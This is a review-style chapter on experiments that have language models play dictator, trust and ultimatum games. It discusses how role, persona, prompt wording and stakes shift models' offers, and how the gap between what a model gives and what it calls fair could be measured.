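| Rule for B | A sends 5, B has 15 | A sends 10, B has 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Repay what A sent | 5 | 10 |
| Leave both with the same money | 5 | 15 |
| Return half of the tripled money | 7.50 | 15 |
| Repay A and split the gain | 10 | 20 |

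The same problem affects questions put to models as players. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), an investor with 100 dollars sends 50 to the receiver, called the "Banker", and the 50 grows to 150. Returning 50 would both repay the investor and leave each player with 100, so a model that gives this answer could be following either rule. The Banker's prompt also states that each player's goal is to earn more, while the investor's prompt does not. A model that returns little might therefore just be following the stated goal.

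Calculating the gap would require the same model to play B under the same rules, without a stated goal. If it returned 10 of the 30 dollars but rated 15 highest, its gap would be 0.33 minus 0.50, or −0.17. Another version of the question could use Cox's control by giving B the 30 dollars through a lottery and leaving A with nothing. A model that still rated 15 dollars highest would be applying a rule about sharing money. If it rated a smaller amount highest, its original rating would be partly about repaying trust.

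## The same model in both roles: direct comparisons

Most of the experiments so far put a model in only one role. Measuring the player-judge gap requires two answers from the same model, the share it gives as player and the share it calls fair as judge. A model that gives 70 dollars out of 100 and calls 50 fair has a gap of +0.20. For people, the gap was roughly −0.22. Several studies come close to measuring this gap in models, but none measures it directly, usually because the second answer isn't a judgment about fairness.

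### What a fair test needs

The two prompts should differ only in the role. For a dictator game, the player's prompt could be:

> You have 100 dollars. You may give any whole number of dollars to a stranger, who keeps whatever you give. How many dollars do you give? Reply with one number.

The judge's prompt would then be:

> A person has 100 dollars. The person may give any whole number of dollars to a stranger, who keeps whatever the person gives. How many dollars is it fair for the person to give? Reply with one number.

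If anything else differs, the gap may measure that difference instead. Earlier results show how large the error could be:

| What has to match | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Pot | Llama 3.2 3B's ultimatum offers fell by about 40 percentage points between a 10-dollar and a 10,000-dollar pot |
| Recipient | DeepSeek-R1 offered human responders 27 points more than AI responders |
| Answer format | GPT-4o usually picked the equal division from a menu but rarely produced it on its own |
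| Stated goal | A role whose prompt says to maximise earnings has a reason to answer "nothing", whatever the model calls fair |

The two questions should also be asked in separate conversations, because a model's first answer can change its second. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, saw this when they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a series of related probabilities. In their scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and one of them has just performed surgery. When Claude estimated how often doctors and nurses operate first, it put the chance that the doctor had performed the surgery at 100% in all 210 runs. When it estimated those rates last, its median answer was 95%.

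Answers about money could carry over in the same way. A model that has just called 50 dollars fair may give 50 to stay consistent, even if it would otherwise have given 70. If the questions have to be asked in the same conversation, the experimenter should run half of the conversations in each order. The first answers from each conversation can then be used to estimate the gap without carryover, and comparing them with the second answers shows how much carries over.

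The number of runs determines how small a gap the experimenter can detect. If the answers in each role have a standard deviation of 20 dollars, the gap has a standard error of about 2.8 dollars with 100 runs per role, so a gap of 3 dollars could easily be chance. As in any of these games, the experimenter would also need more than one wording, and so several matched pairs of prompts.

The judge's prompt above describes a person dividing the money, but the player is a language model, and a model might apply different standards to the two. Suppose a model gives 70 dollars, calls 50 fair for a person, and calls 70 fair for an AI that has no use for money. Its gap is +0.20 by its standard for people and zero by its standard for AIs. Asking the judge about both kinds of divider would show whether a generous model is exceeding its own standard or following a separate standard for AIs.

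### Player, adviser and "Player A"

The most direct role comparison comes from a Federal Reserve working paper. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) the same dictator game in three framings:

- The direct prompt says that a pot "must be divided between us" and asks what proportion the model will offer "to me".
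- The Player A prompt describes a game between Player A and Player B, tells the model "You are Player A", and asks for the proportion.
- The adviser prompt gives the same description and asks the model to help Player A choose. It adds a reminder that Player A wants the highest possible number of points.

They also varied the size of the pot, and some prompts asked for a rationale. With 120 answers from each model, they fitted a linear regression for the proportion $p$ that the model offers or recommends:

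$$p = a + r + c \times \text{pot} + d \times \text{rationale} + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is the adviser's average when the prompt doesn't ask for a rationale, and $r$ is the shift when the model takes another role. For Mistral Small 3.1, $a$ is 0.008 and $r$ for Player A is 0.429, so the model recommends offering about 1% of the pot but offers about 44% when it is Player A. Asking for a rationale adds 0.064 to its offers. The size of the pot has little effect for any of the models.

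Adding up the coefficients in this way gives an average for each role, without a rationale:

| Model | Adviser | Player A | Direct player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
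| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The adviser's prompt states a goal of earning points, which the other two prompts leave out. Offering nothing is the right answer for a player who only wants points, so the adviser's recommendation is weak evidence of what the model calls fair. If the adviser counted as a judge, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout would each have a gap of about +0.43 as Player A, but the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the role from the effect of removing the goal. Putting the sentence about points in both prompts or in neither would remove this confound.

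Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment has a similar weakness, since only its adviser prompts mentioned an economic problem. Both experiments suggest that some models give much more as players than they recommend as advisers, but neither shows that the change of role causes the difference.

OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away about half of the pot to a player who wanted as many points as possible, so the stated goal can't explain their recommendations. They may have put fairness ahead of the player's goal, or they may have misread the game.

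Some models may have misread the game because of an unusual rule. The recipient in a dictator game normally has no say, but here Player B can reject the offer, and Player A then keeps the whole pot. Player A loses nothing by being rejected, so the selfish offer is still zero. But the rule makes the game look like an ultimatum game, and some models justified their offers as if it were one. Phi 4 justified an offer of 0.4 partly by noting that offers of around 40% to 50% are "commonly accepted". Gemma 3 wrote, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", although a rejection would have left it with everything. Some of the equal splits in the table may therefore reflect attempts to avoid rejection, which would make sense in an ultimatum game, rather than generosity.

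Cook and colleagues ran a check with a related game, in which Player B chooses which of the two portions to take. An equal split is then both the fair choice and the selfish one. The eight models they report all averaged between 45% and 60%, and changing the role moved the average by no more than about 4 points, so a change of role does not always shift a model's numbers. But a model that always answers "half" would also pass this check, so it is informative mainly for models that offered little in the dictator game, such as Gemma 3, which evidently distinguishes between the two games.

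The direct prompt also changes the recipient from Player B to "me", who appears to be the user. If the models were generous mainly to please the user, their direct offers should be higher than their offers as Player A. Only Llama 4 Maverick and Phi 4 clearly offered the user more. Both Mistral Small models and both reasoning versions of Phi 4 offered the user less.

The averages may also combine two distinct kinds of answer, since Cook and colleagues found that several models' offers cluster near zero and near half. For example, Mistral Small 3.1's direct average of 0.16 could come from offering half in about a third of runs and nothing in the rest.

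*GPT-3.5 Altruistic Advice Is Sensitive to Reciprocal Concerns but Not to Strategic Risk* (Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) summarises its result in its title. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and half of the models that Cook and colleagues tested recommended offering almost nothing once the prompt stated the player's goal. So language models don't always give altruistic advice.

### Estimating the dislike of inequality

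Cook and colleagues also fitted the offers to a version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula. With a pot of 1 and an offer of $p$, Player A's utility is:

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The letters are the reverse of the usual ones. Here $\alpha$ measures the dislike of being ahead, because $1-2p$ is positive when Player A keeps more than half, and $\beta$ measures the dislike of being behind. The paper reports the estimates as natural logarithms. Converted back, some of them are:

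| Player | Dislike of being ahead (α) | Dislike of being behind (β) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| People | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The human values come from a 2022 meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi. Cook and colleagues don't say whether they swapped the letters to match their own formula, so the two human values may be in the wrong columns. That error would make little difference, because the values are close and nearly all the model estimates are well above both. Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could fit, except Maverick, is more averse to inequality than people are. They couldn't fit Gemma 3, because it always offered zero.

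The size of these estimates is hard to take literally. A player with an $\alpha$ above 1 would burn a dollar of her own money to reduce her lead by a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt's original version rules out such behavior, and dictator game offers provide no evidence of it, because the money a dictator gives up always goes to someone.

A more serious problem is that the offers can't determine all three parameters. The fit assumes that a model chooses each offer with a probability proportional to $e^{v(p)/\lambda}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more random choices. As the offer rises towards half, $v(p)/\lambda$ changes at a rate of $(2\alpha-1)/\lambda$. Above half, it falls at a rate of $(1+2\beta)/\lambda$. The data can determine these two slopes, but the slopes depend on three unknowns, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, so many combinations of values fit equally well.

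For Mistral Small 3.1, the published estimates are $\alpha = 1.53$, $\beta = 2.09$ and $\lambda = 0.29$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.85, $\beta$ to 0.38 and $\lambda$ to 0.10 predicts the same pattern of offers, apart from rounding, so the offers give no reason to prefer either set. Yet the published estimates imply an aversion to being behind about four times as strong as people's, while the alternative values imply one weaker than people's.

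If $\beta$ isn't negative, the two slopes imply an $\alpha$ of at least about 0.7 for every fitted model except Maverick, and both human values are below that. So the offers still suggest that most of these models dislike being ahead more than people do, provided the offers are gifts and not attempts to win acceptance. The offers don't allow a reliable comparison with people on the dislike of being behind.

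The formula also allows only one peak, at zero or at half, so it can't describe a model such as Llama 4 Scout, whose offers move between zero and half depending on the role. The estimate of $\alpha$ for Scout is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.88 for $\log \alpha$. Cook and colleagues describe the preferences they found as malleable, because disguising the game or altering a model's internal activity often moved its offers towards zero, while personas usually had less effect. It is therefore risky to treat any one estimate as a stable property of a model.

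### Giving the judge a stake

Hosseini and Khanna first tested four models as judges, dividing items among other people. They then gave each model a problem with the same structure in which it was also one of the recipients. The models' answers changed between the two problems, whereas people's answers did not differ significantly when Herreiner and Puppe ran the original questionnaire.

Hosseini and Khanna then kept the problem fixed and had the model take different recipients' roles. In some cases the model shifted towards favouring itself, and in others it gave up value to benefit the other recipients.

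The earlier problem with Ann, Ben and Cem helps show why the experimenter should rotate the roles. Giving the last 5 units of money to Ben makes everyone equally well off, while giving them to Cem makes the division envy-free. If a model playing Cem takes the money, it may be favouring itself, or it may prefer envy-free divisions whoever benefits. It is following a rule about fairness if it also gives the money to Cem when it plays Ann or Ben, and favouring itself if it gives the money to whichever recipient it is playing.

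Opposite shifts can also cancel out in an average. A model that takes 5 units too many in one role and gives away 5 too many in another has an average shift of zero, although its stake changed its answer both times. The same could happen in the trust game if a model demands more than it calls fair when it is the receiver but sends more than it calls fair when it is the sender. Experimenters should therefore report the gap for each role before averaging.

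This design comes closer to a fair test than the adviser comparison, because the problem stays the same and neither prompt adds an extra goal. It still compares two verdicts, though, because Hosseini and Khanna describe all of their prompts as asking for the fairest allocation. The participant is therefore judging a division in which it has a stake. The results show that a stake can bias what a model calls fair, but not whether the model would act on its verdict if it were simply asked to choose.

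### Self-description and choice

A model can also judge itself. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with how often they chose altruistic options.

For the self-rating, each model scored 15 statements about its own altruism from 1 to 7, three times. The average was 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5% by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. For the choices, each model went through 17 scenarios three times and picked one of two options in each. In one of them, it could keep 10 dollars or split it 5 and 5. The models picked the option that favoured the other person 65.6% of the time.

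Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism by about 12 percentage points on average, and calls this a "virtue signaling gap". The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two percentages it compares are on different scales. The 77.5% for self-reported altruism is a converted rating of 5.65 out of 7, not a prediction of how often the model will choose the altruistic option. Dividing 5.65 by 7 would be about as natural a conversion, and it gives 81%.

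The other percentage, 65.6%, depends on the choice of scenarios, which range from splitting 10 dollars to swimming out to save a drowning stranger. Replacing a few dangerous rescues with small favours would probably raise it without any change in the models. A matched self-rating question would be something like "In how many of these 17 scenarios would you choose the option that helps the other person?" The difference between the answer and the actual count would be easy to interpret.

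Comparing the order of the models avoids some of this trouble, since it doesn't require the scales to match. If self-ratings are informative, models that rate themselves higher should also choose the altruistic option more often. A few of the results are:

| Model | Self-rating | Altruistic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 85% |
| Mistral Nemo | 79% | 48% |
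| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 62% |

Across all 24 models the correlation was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The scores for individual models are also coarse. Andric used a low temperature, so the three repeats probably gave nearly the same answers. Changing the answer to one scenario moves a model's score by about 6 points, more than the 5-point margin Andric allows for a "well-calibrated" model.

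The scenarios also told the model that it was advising a friend. Andric chose this framing to reduce hedging, and acknowledges that the model is then recommending altruism to someone else. A model could give away its own money and still advise a friend to keep theirs. The self-rating isn't a judge's verdict either, since it covers the model's own generosity and not how much others should give. The study is best read as a test of whether models' self-descriptions match their advice.

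Andric's pilot version may be more relevant to the money games. It offered a third, balanced option in each scenario, and every model always chose it. This is consistent with the equal splits that most models make in dictator games. The final version removed the balanced option to make the models differ, so many of its choices are between two answers that the models might never have given freely.

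### Sharing with someone the model has condemned

In one of Vitali and Banaji's pilot experiments, a model passes judgment on someone and then decides how much money to share with that person. It works like this:

1. The model learns that a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and says which of them is more likely to be a doctor.
2. It reads the opinion of "Person X", who says either that the man is more likely to be a doctor or that the two are equally likely.
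3. It rates Person X's statement for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.
4. It receives an imaginary 30 cents and can share any amount with Person X.

The last step is a small dictator game with a recipient the model has just judged. Vitali and Banaji ran it 210 times for each model and each version of Person X:

| Model | Shared if Person X says the man is more likely | Shared if Person X says equally likely |
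|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 cents | 15 cents |
| GPT-4o | 14 cents | 15 cents |

People who played the original version for real money also shared less with the Person X who favoured the man. Claude, which otherwise gives half, cut its giving to that Person X as far as it could. GPT-4o also rated that Person X poorly, but the amount it gave changed by only one cent, which is statistically significant but negligible in size. It seems to have kept to its habit of splitting money equally even with a recipient it rated poorly.

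All four steps take place in one conversation, so the rating may have influenced the gift. Claude had just given Person X very low marks, and sharing nothing is consistent with them. Wu and colleagues found something similar in their punishment experiments, where models punished more after reporting their feelings. A version without the rating step would show whether Claude withholds money from Person X even when it hasn't just written down a score.

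Vitali and Banaji call the wider pattern hypocrisy, because both models rely on gender statistics in their own estimates and then condemn Person X for doing the same. That charge may be unfair, because the models' negative judgments of Person X are consistent with their own answers. Both models answered "never" in at least 99% of runs when estimating how often nurses perform surgery. If only doctors operate, a man and a woman who have both operated are equally certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong to favour the man. Claude answered "equally likely" in every run of the sharing experiment, and GPT-4o did so in all but one.

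This may or may not be hypocrisy, but the models were judging a statement about doctors, not a division of money. To measure the player-judge gap, the experimenter would have to ask them in a separate conversation how much of the 30 cents it would be fair to give Person X. For the Person X who favours the man, Claude's gap would be zero if it answered "nothing" and −0.50 if it answered "half". A gap of −0.50 would mean that Claude gave Person X less than it judged fair. GPT-4o's gap would be +0.47 if it answered "nothing" and close to zero if it answered "half".

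## Personas: how far an assigned character changes the play

A persona may change both how a model plays and how it judges. Some experimenters assign personas to simulate a varied group of people, and others do it to see how far an instruction can move a model from its default play.

Persona prompts differ in how much they reveal about the choice the model has to make:

| Type of prompt | Example | What the model still has to work out |
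|---|---|---|
| Demographic identity | "You are a 54-year-old secretary." | Whether such a person is generous, and how much she would give |
| Named trait | "You are a selfish person." | How much a selfish person would give |
| Decision rule | "Maximise your own payoff." | Which option pays the most |

A model that changes its play when given only an age and a job must be drawing on some association between such people and generosity, whereas one that follows a decision rule may only be doing arithmetic.

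### Naming a trait or stating the rule

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of prompt in Llama 3 8B, a "weak" one that named a trait and a "strong" one that stated the decision rule that goes with it. The model chose between two ways of splitting money with an anonymous partner, for 240 different pairs of splits shown five times each. The researchers then estimated how closely its choices followed each of four motives, with a higher number meaning a closer fit.

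| Weak prompt: "you are..." | Strong prompt: "you prioritize..." | No persona | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a self-interested person | maximizing your own payoff | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.680 |
| a competitive person | maximizing your relative advantage | 0.256 | 0.578 | 0.674 |
| an equality-minded person | minimizing the payoff gap | 0.085 | 0.522 | 0.798 |
| a social-welfare-oriented person | maximizing the total payoff | 0.086 | 0.468 | 0.781 |

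The researchers call the strong prompt an artificial upper bound because it states the criterion they use for scoring. If a model can have 60 dollars or 40, and its prompt says to maximise its own payoff, it only has to pick the larger amount. Choosing 60 shows that it can follow the instruction, but not what it would choose without it. The adviser prompt in Cook and colleagues' experiment had the same problem, because it stated the goal of earning points.

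Cases where a model doesn't fully follow its instructions are more informative than cases where it does. The self-interest rule raised Llama 3 8B's score only to 0.680, while one method of steering the model's internal activity raised it to 0.880, so the rule did not produce the most selfish play the model was capable of. The model may have misread some of the payoffs, or some other tendency may have made it less selfish.

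The weak prompt that called Llama 3 8B equality-minded changed its choices a great deal, but the one that called it self-interested changed nothing. Perhaps the model already gives most weight to its own payoff when it compares two fixed splits, so the label adds little. This lack of effect may not carry over to open questions. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B could name any amount, and a selfish persona roughly halved its gifts.

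### Random human identities

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran a much larger test of demographic identities. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each played 10,000 dictator games. For every game, a program randomly drew a new character with an age, gender, education, marital status, race, income, job and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types.

The recipient also varied: a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. Both players started with the same sum, and the dictator received an extra 10 to 100 dollars to share. In some games the dictator could also take money from the recipient.

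Each model had to calculate the final payoffs, and Ma dropped every game in which it got them wrong. That left 96% of GPT-4o's games but 5% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. The filter may distort the weaker models' results, since the payoffs are easier to calculate when the gift is zero.

Ma then estimated how each feature of the character and the game changed the share given, and checked whether the direction matched human studies. Those studies gave an expected direction for 12 of the 14 features. Eight of the 12 describe the character and four describe the game, and the models did better on the game:

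| Model | Character features that match (of 8) | Game features that match (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 1 |
| All ten models | 32 of 80 | 26 of 40 |

Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would later meet, as people do. Ma concludes that assigning a human identity is not enough to produce human-like behaviour. That seems right for the models as a group, but Llama 3.1 405B is a clear exception, at least in the direction of its responses. Direction is a lenient standard because a model could respond ten times as strongly as people and still match them in direction.

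None of the character features had a significant effect on GPT-4o's giving. Ma had more than 9,500 usable games from the model, so a lack of data doesn't explain this result. Ma suggests that training to remove social bias may be responsible. If so, the developer might welcome the fact that GPT-4o doesn't give more or less depending on the gender or age in its prompt, but this also makes it a poor stand-in for a varied group of people.

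The random identities also did not produce a human-like spread of gifts. Gifts from most models clustered at nothing and half. People favour these amounts too, but in Engel's data about 42% of gifts are something other than nothing, half or everything.

In a parallel set of games, the models predicted what a described person would do instead of playing as that person. GPT-4o matched the human direction on four features when predicting and on two when playing. It therefore seems to have lacked detailed knowledge of how different people give, rather than just failing to use that knowledge when playing.

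### Sixty synthetic Americans

Cook and colleagues used richer descriptions. They took 60 personas from a dataset, released by NVIDIA in 2025, that was designed to mirror the US population. One persona, Kayla, is a 54-year-old secretary with "Southern charm" and an occasional competitive streak. They varied the wording of the instruction to adopt the persona and placed it either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They collected about 25,000 dictator offers from each of seven models.

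They then measured how much of the variation in each model's offers the persona explained. The figure would be 100% if each persona always offered its own fixed amount, and zero if all the personas offered the same amount on average. It was about two thirds for Gemma 3, but no more than 6% for any of the other six models.

Cook and colleagues found that swapping one persona for another has a limited effect, which is narrower than their conclusion that personas have a limited effect. Suppose a model offers 50% without a persona and 40% with any of the 60 personas. The choice of persona would explain none of the variation in offers, even though adopting any persona would lower the offer by 10 points. Comparing offers with and without a persona would detect this effect.

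Without a persona, Gemma 3 always offered nothing in the direct version of the game, but with one it often made a positive offer. Its offers were lower when the persona had studied business, education or a technical subject. Personas may raise Gemma's offers by drawing it away from the textbook reasoning about rational self-interest that it otherwise gives for offering nothing.

However, moving the instruction between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma's average offer by about 18 percentage points, even though the persona and the game stayed the same.

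A model may also be playing its part well when the persona has only a small effect, because a real person's job and home town might be weak predictors of how much she would give. To judge whether 6% is too low, an experimenter would need the same figure for people described in equal detail.

In one answer, Mistral Small 3.1 plays Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree. It offers 45% and explains the offer in terms of risks, benefits and professional values. Cook and colleagues take this as typical of how models respond to personas, because the persona changes the justification but not the preference for fairness.

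Kathleen's persona may have raised her offer as well as changing her explanation, if she played the direct version of the game, which the sample persona prompt uses. In that version, Mistral Small 3.1 offered only about 22% on average when it had no persona and had to give a rationale. A single answer can't settle whether the persona raised the offer. Kathleen's reasoning is also confused. She notes that a rejection would leave her with the entire pot, then defends her offer partly because it gives the other player a reason to accept.

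### Adjusting the strength of a trait

Researchers were already assigning named traits in 2023, when Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell had GPT-3.5 play cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish characters, along with a control, mainly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that the model's behaviour fit the descriptions only to some extent. Later work has used traits of adjustable strength instead of a few fixed characters.

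Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, wrote two prompts for each trait, one describing a person who has a lot of it and one describing a person who has little. At each step, the model scores every possible next token under both prompts. The researchers combine the scores like this:

$$P' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(P_A + \lambda\,(P_A - P_B)\big)$$

$P_A$ is the score under the high-trait prompt and $P_B$ is the score under the low-trait prompt. The softmax function turns the combined scores into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the trait. As an invented example, suppose the model is choosing between giving 50 dollars and giving nothing. These options score 2 and 1 under the high-trait prompt, and 1 and 2 under the low-trait prompt.

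| λ | Score for 50 dollars | Score for nothing | Chance of giving 50 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | 11 | Almost 0% |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 12 | −9 | Almost 100% |

At $\lambda = 0$ only the high-trait prompt affects the output, and at $\lambda = -1$ only the low-trait prompt does. Values between −1 and 0 blend the two, while values outside that range exaggerate the difference between them.

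For the dictator game, Yeh and colleagues used values from −30 to 30 in steps of 10. None of these values blends the two descriptions, so the experiment compares increasingly exaggerated characters and provides little evidence about people who are moderately honest or moderately agreeable.

The model had 100 dollars' worth of rewards to divide with a coworker. The traits came from HEXACO, a standard six-trait model of personality. The correlation between $\lambda$ and the gift was 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality, and the three traits rank in the same order in human studies. The result for emotionality suggests that exaggerating a description does not by itself make the model more generous.

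The strong result for honesty-humility is less surprising given that the trait covers fairness and greed. In the high-trait prompt, the character never takes advantage of others and has no interest in a lavish lifestyle, which is close to an instruction to share. Yeh and colleagues chose concrete descriptions because they found that models act on them more reliably than on abstract ones. But a sufficiently concrete trait becomes a decision rule, and the test again measures whether the model obeys the prompt.

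### Greedy and selfless bargainers

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* tested whether models fully act out an extreme character. Six models played 2,700 ultimatum games over 10 dollars, with each player described as greedy, fair or selfless. Unlike in the standard game, a rejection led to another round of bargaining, and the players got nothing only if they had not agreed after five rounds.

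The researchers set a norm for each character's opening offer. A greedy proposer should keep at least 70% of the pot, a fair one 50%, and a selfless one at most 30%. Before naming an amount, each proposer also picked a label for its strategy, such as proposing "greedily" or "generously".

Greedy proposers chose a strategy labelled greedy in 896 of 899 opening moves, and selfless proposers chose one labelled generous in 740 of 899. The amounts fitted the characters less well than the labels did, with greedy proposers ending up with 60% to 64% of the pot on average. The researchers suggest that training models to be cooperative may limit how far they will play selfish or selfless characters.

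The comparison for greedy proposers is somewhat unfair, because the 70% norm applies to the opening offer, while the 60% to 64% comes from the final agreement. Even a greedy player may have to settle for less when the other side can refuse. Greedy proposers' opening offers also fell short of the norm, missing it by about 60 cents more than fair proposers' offers missed theirs, but the risk of rejection could explain that too.

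Selfless proposers provide better evidence for the researchers' explanation. Their opening offers also missed the norm by almost 60 cents more than fair proposers' did, and fear of rejection is an unlikely reason for a selfless player to keep more of the money. In about one in six openings they didn't choose a generous strategy, which accounts for some of the shortfall. The rest of the shortfall suggests that something pulls their offers towards an equal split.

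Selfless responders show a similar tendency. When they accepted an offer they labelled unfavourable, they still received an average of 4.37 dollars out of 10. The label may be misleading, since the prompt did not specify for whom the offer was unfavourable.

The researchers did not test base models, as they acknowledge, so the experiment can't show that training caused the pull. Having models with greedy and selfless personas play the dictator game would at least remove the risk of rejection.

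### Does the verdict move with the play?

These experiments measure how a persona changes a model's play, and in Ma's case its predictions, but not what the model calls fair. Mannekote and colleagues compared models' stated beliefs with how they played as various personas, but those beliefs were about what people would do, not what they should do.

To measure the player-judge gap under a persona, an experimenter would put the same persona in both prompts and ask the two questions in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives 50 dollars out of 100 by default and calls 50 fair. When its prompt describes it as selfish, it gives 10. Its verdict could then go either way:

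| Condition | Gives | Calls fair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Selfish persona, verdict stays fixed | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |
| Selfish persona, verdict moves with play | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a persona changes how a model plays but not what it judges to be fair, the model is playing someone who knows what is fair and doesn't do it, much as people do in the dictator game. If its judgment changes as well, the persona has altered its standard of fairness.

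Under the norm-following formula, a player dividing 10 dollars with norm $c^*$ and sensitivity $\gamma$ does best to give $c^* - 1/(2\gamma)$. A player with $c^* = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ gives 4 dollars. A selfish persona could reduce this to 1 dollar either by making the player less sensitive to the norm ($\gamma = 0.125$) or by lowering the norm itself ($c^* = 2$). Both changes produce the same gift, so only the model's verdict as a judge can distinguish them.

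If a model assigned a selfish persona gives 10 dollars as the fair amount, the verdict would still be ambiguous. It might reflect the model's own standard under the persona or its guess at what a selfish person would say. Krupka and Weber's method, which asks respondents to predict what others will call appropriate, could help, because even a selfish person can predict this accurately. If the model calls 10 dollars fair but predicts that most people will say 50, the persona has changed the opinion it gives in character but not its estimate of the shared norm.

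A useful control would be to give the judge a decision rule, such as "Maximise your own payoff", instead of a persona. The judge has no money in the game, so the rule should not change its verdict. If the verdict falls anyway, the selfish tone of the prompt is enough to lower it, and a similar fall under a selfish persona would be weaker evidence that the persona itself caused it.

The experimenter could also strengthen the trait in small steps, as Yeh and colleagues' method allows, and ask both questions at each step. If gifts rose from 10 to 70 dollars while the verdict stayed at 50, the gap would rise from −0.40 to +0.20, and the model's default gap would be only one value in that range.

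## Stakes, wording and reasoning: what happens when incentives change

When an experimenter raises the pot from 10 to 1,000 dollars, sharing the same fraction of it costs a human dictator a hundred times as much. A language model normally receives nothing in either case, so the larger pot changes only the prompt. The model may still answer differently, because it learned from text in which people treat large and small sums differently.

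Removing the incentive also just means rewording the prompt. In a 25-round decision task, Wang and colleagues created a "no incentive" condition by replacing the system message with one that asked for the solutions the model liked most.

### Payoffs with consequences

An experimenter could give a game real consequences by paying a real recipient whatever the model gives, or by taking the gift out of its user's money. The experimenter could also offer the model something it might use, such as computing power. The closest experiment to this, in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), tests choices about risk rather than sharing. Models choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 game tokens half the time and nothing otherwise, and the sure amount varies from 5 to 15. A model that only compares expected values switches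 from the gamble to the sure payoff at 10.

They then varied what the payoff was (money, game tokens, GPU cores or a change to the model's internal activity that affects its helpfulness) and who received it (a user, another model or the model itself). Many of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were surprisingly insensitive to the type of payoff and treated each choice as an arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 5, the exception, was more cautious, and its caution depended more on the context.

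Some of that sensitivity may be noise. Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time, which shouldn't matter if its risk preferences were stable. The same changes in presentation had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

If a model treats GPU cores for itself like dollars for someone else, a bigger pot gives it no more reason to keep a larger share. But a model's choices could be unaffected by the type of payoff in a gamble and still depend on who gets the money in a dictator game, where the only decision is how to split it.

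### What a larger pot should change

The formulas for fairness make different predictions about stakes. Under inequality aversion, multiplying the pot by ten multiplies every term in the player's utility by ten, so her preferred share stays the same. The norm formula predicts that the share rises. If the norm is half of a pot of $M$ dollars and the penalty depends on the shortfall in dollars, the best share to give is:

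$$s = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\gamma M}$$

A dictator with $\gamma = 0.25$ gives 30% of 10 dollars but 48% of 100 dollars. If the penalty instead depends on the shortfall as a fraction of the pot, the best share to give becomes $1/2 - M/(2\gamma)$, which falls as the pot grows. This matches the direction of people's behavior, since they give a slightly smaller share of larger pots.

No single response to a larger pot is therefore correct. But under each formula, the share either stays constant or moves in one direction as the pot grows, so a share that falls and then rises again is hard to explain as a stable preference about money.

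Standard theory predicts that multiplying every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor will not change how players behave. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested factors from 0.01 to 1,000 by having five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves. The scale substantially changed how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models.

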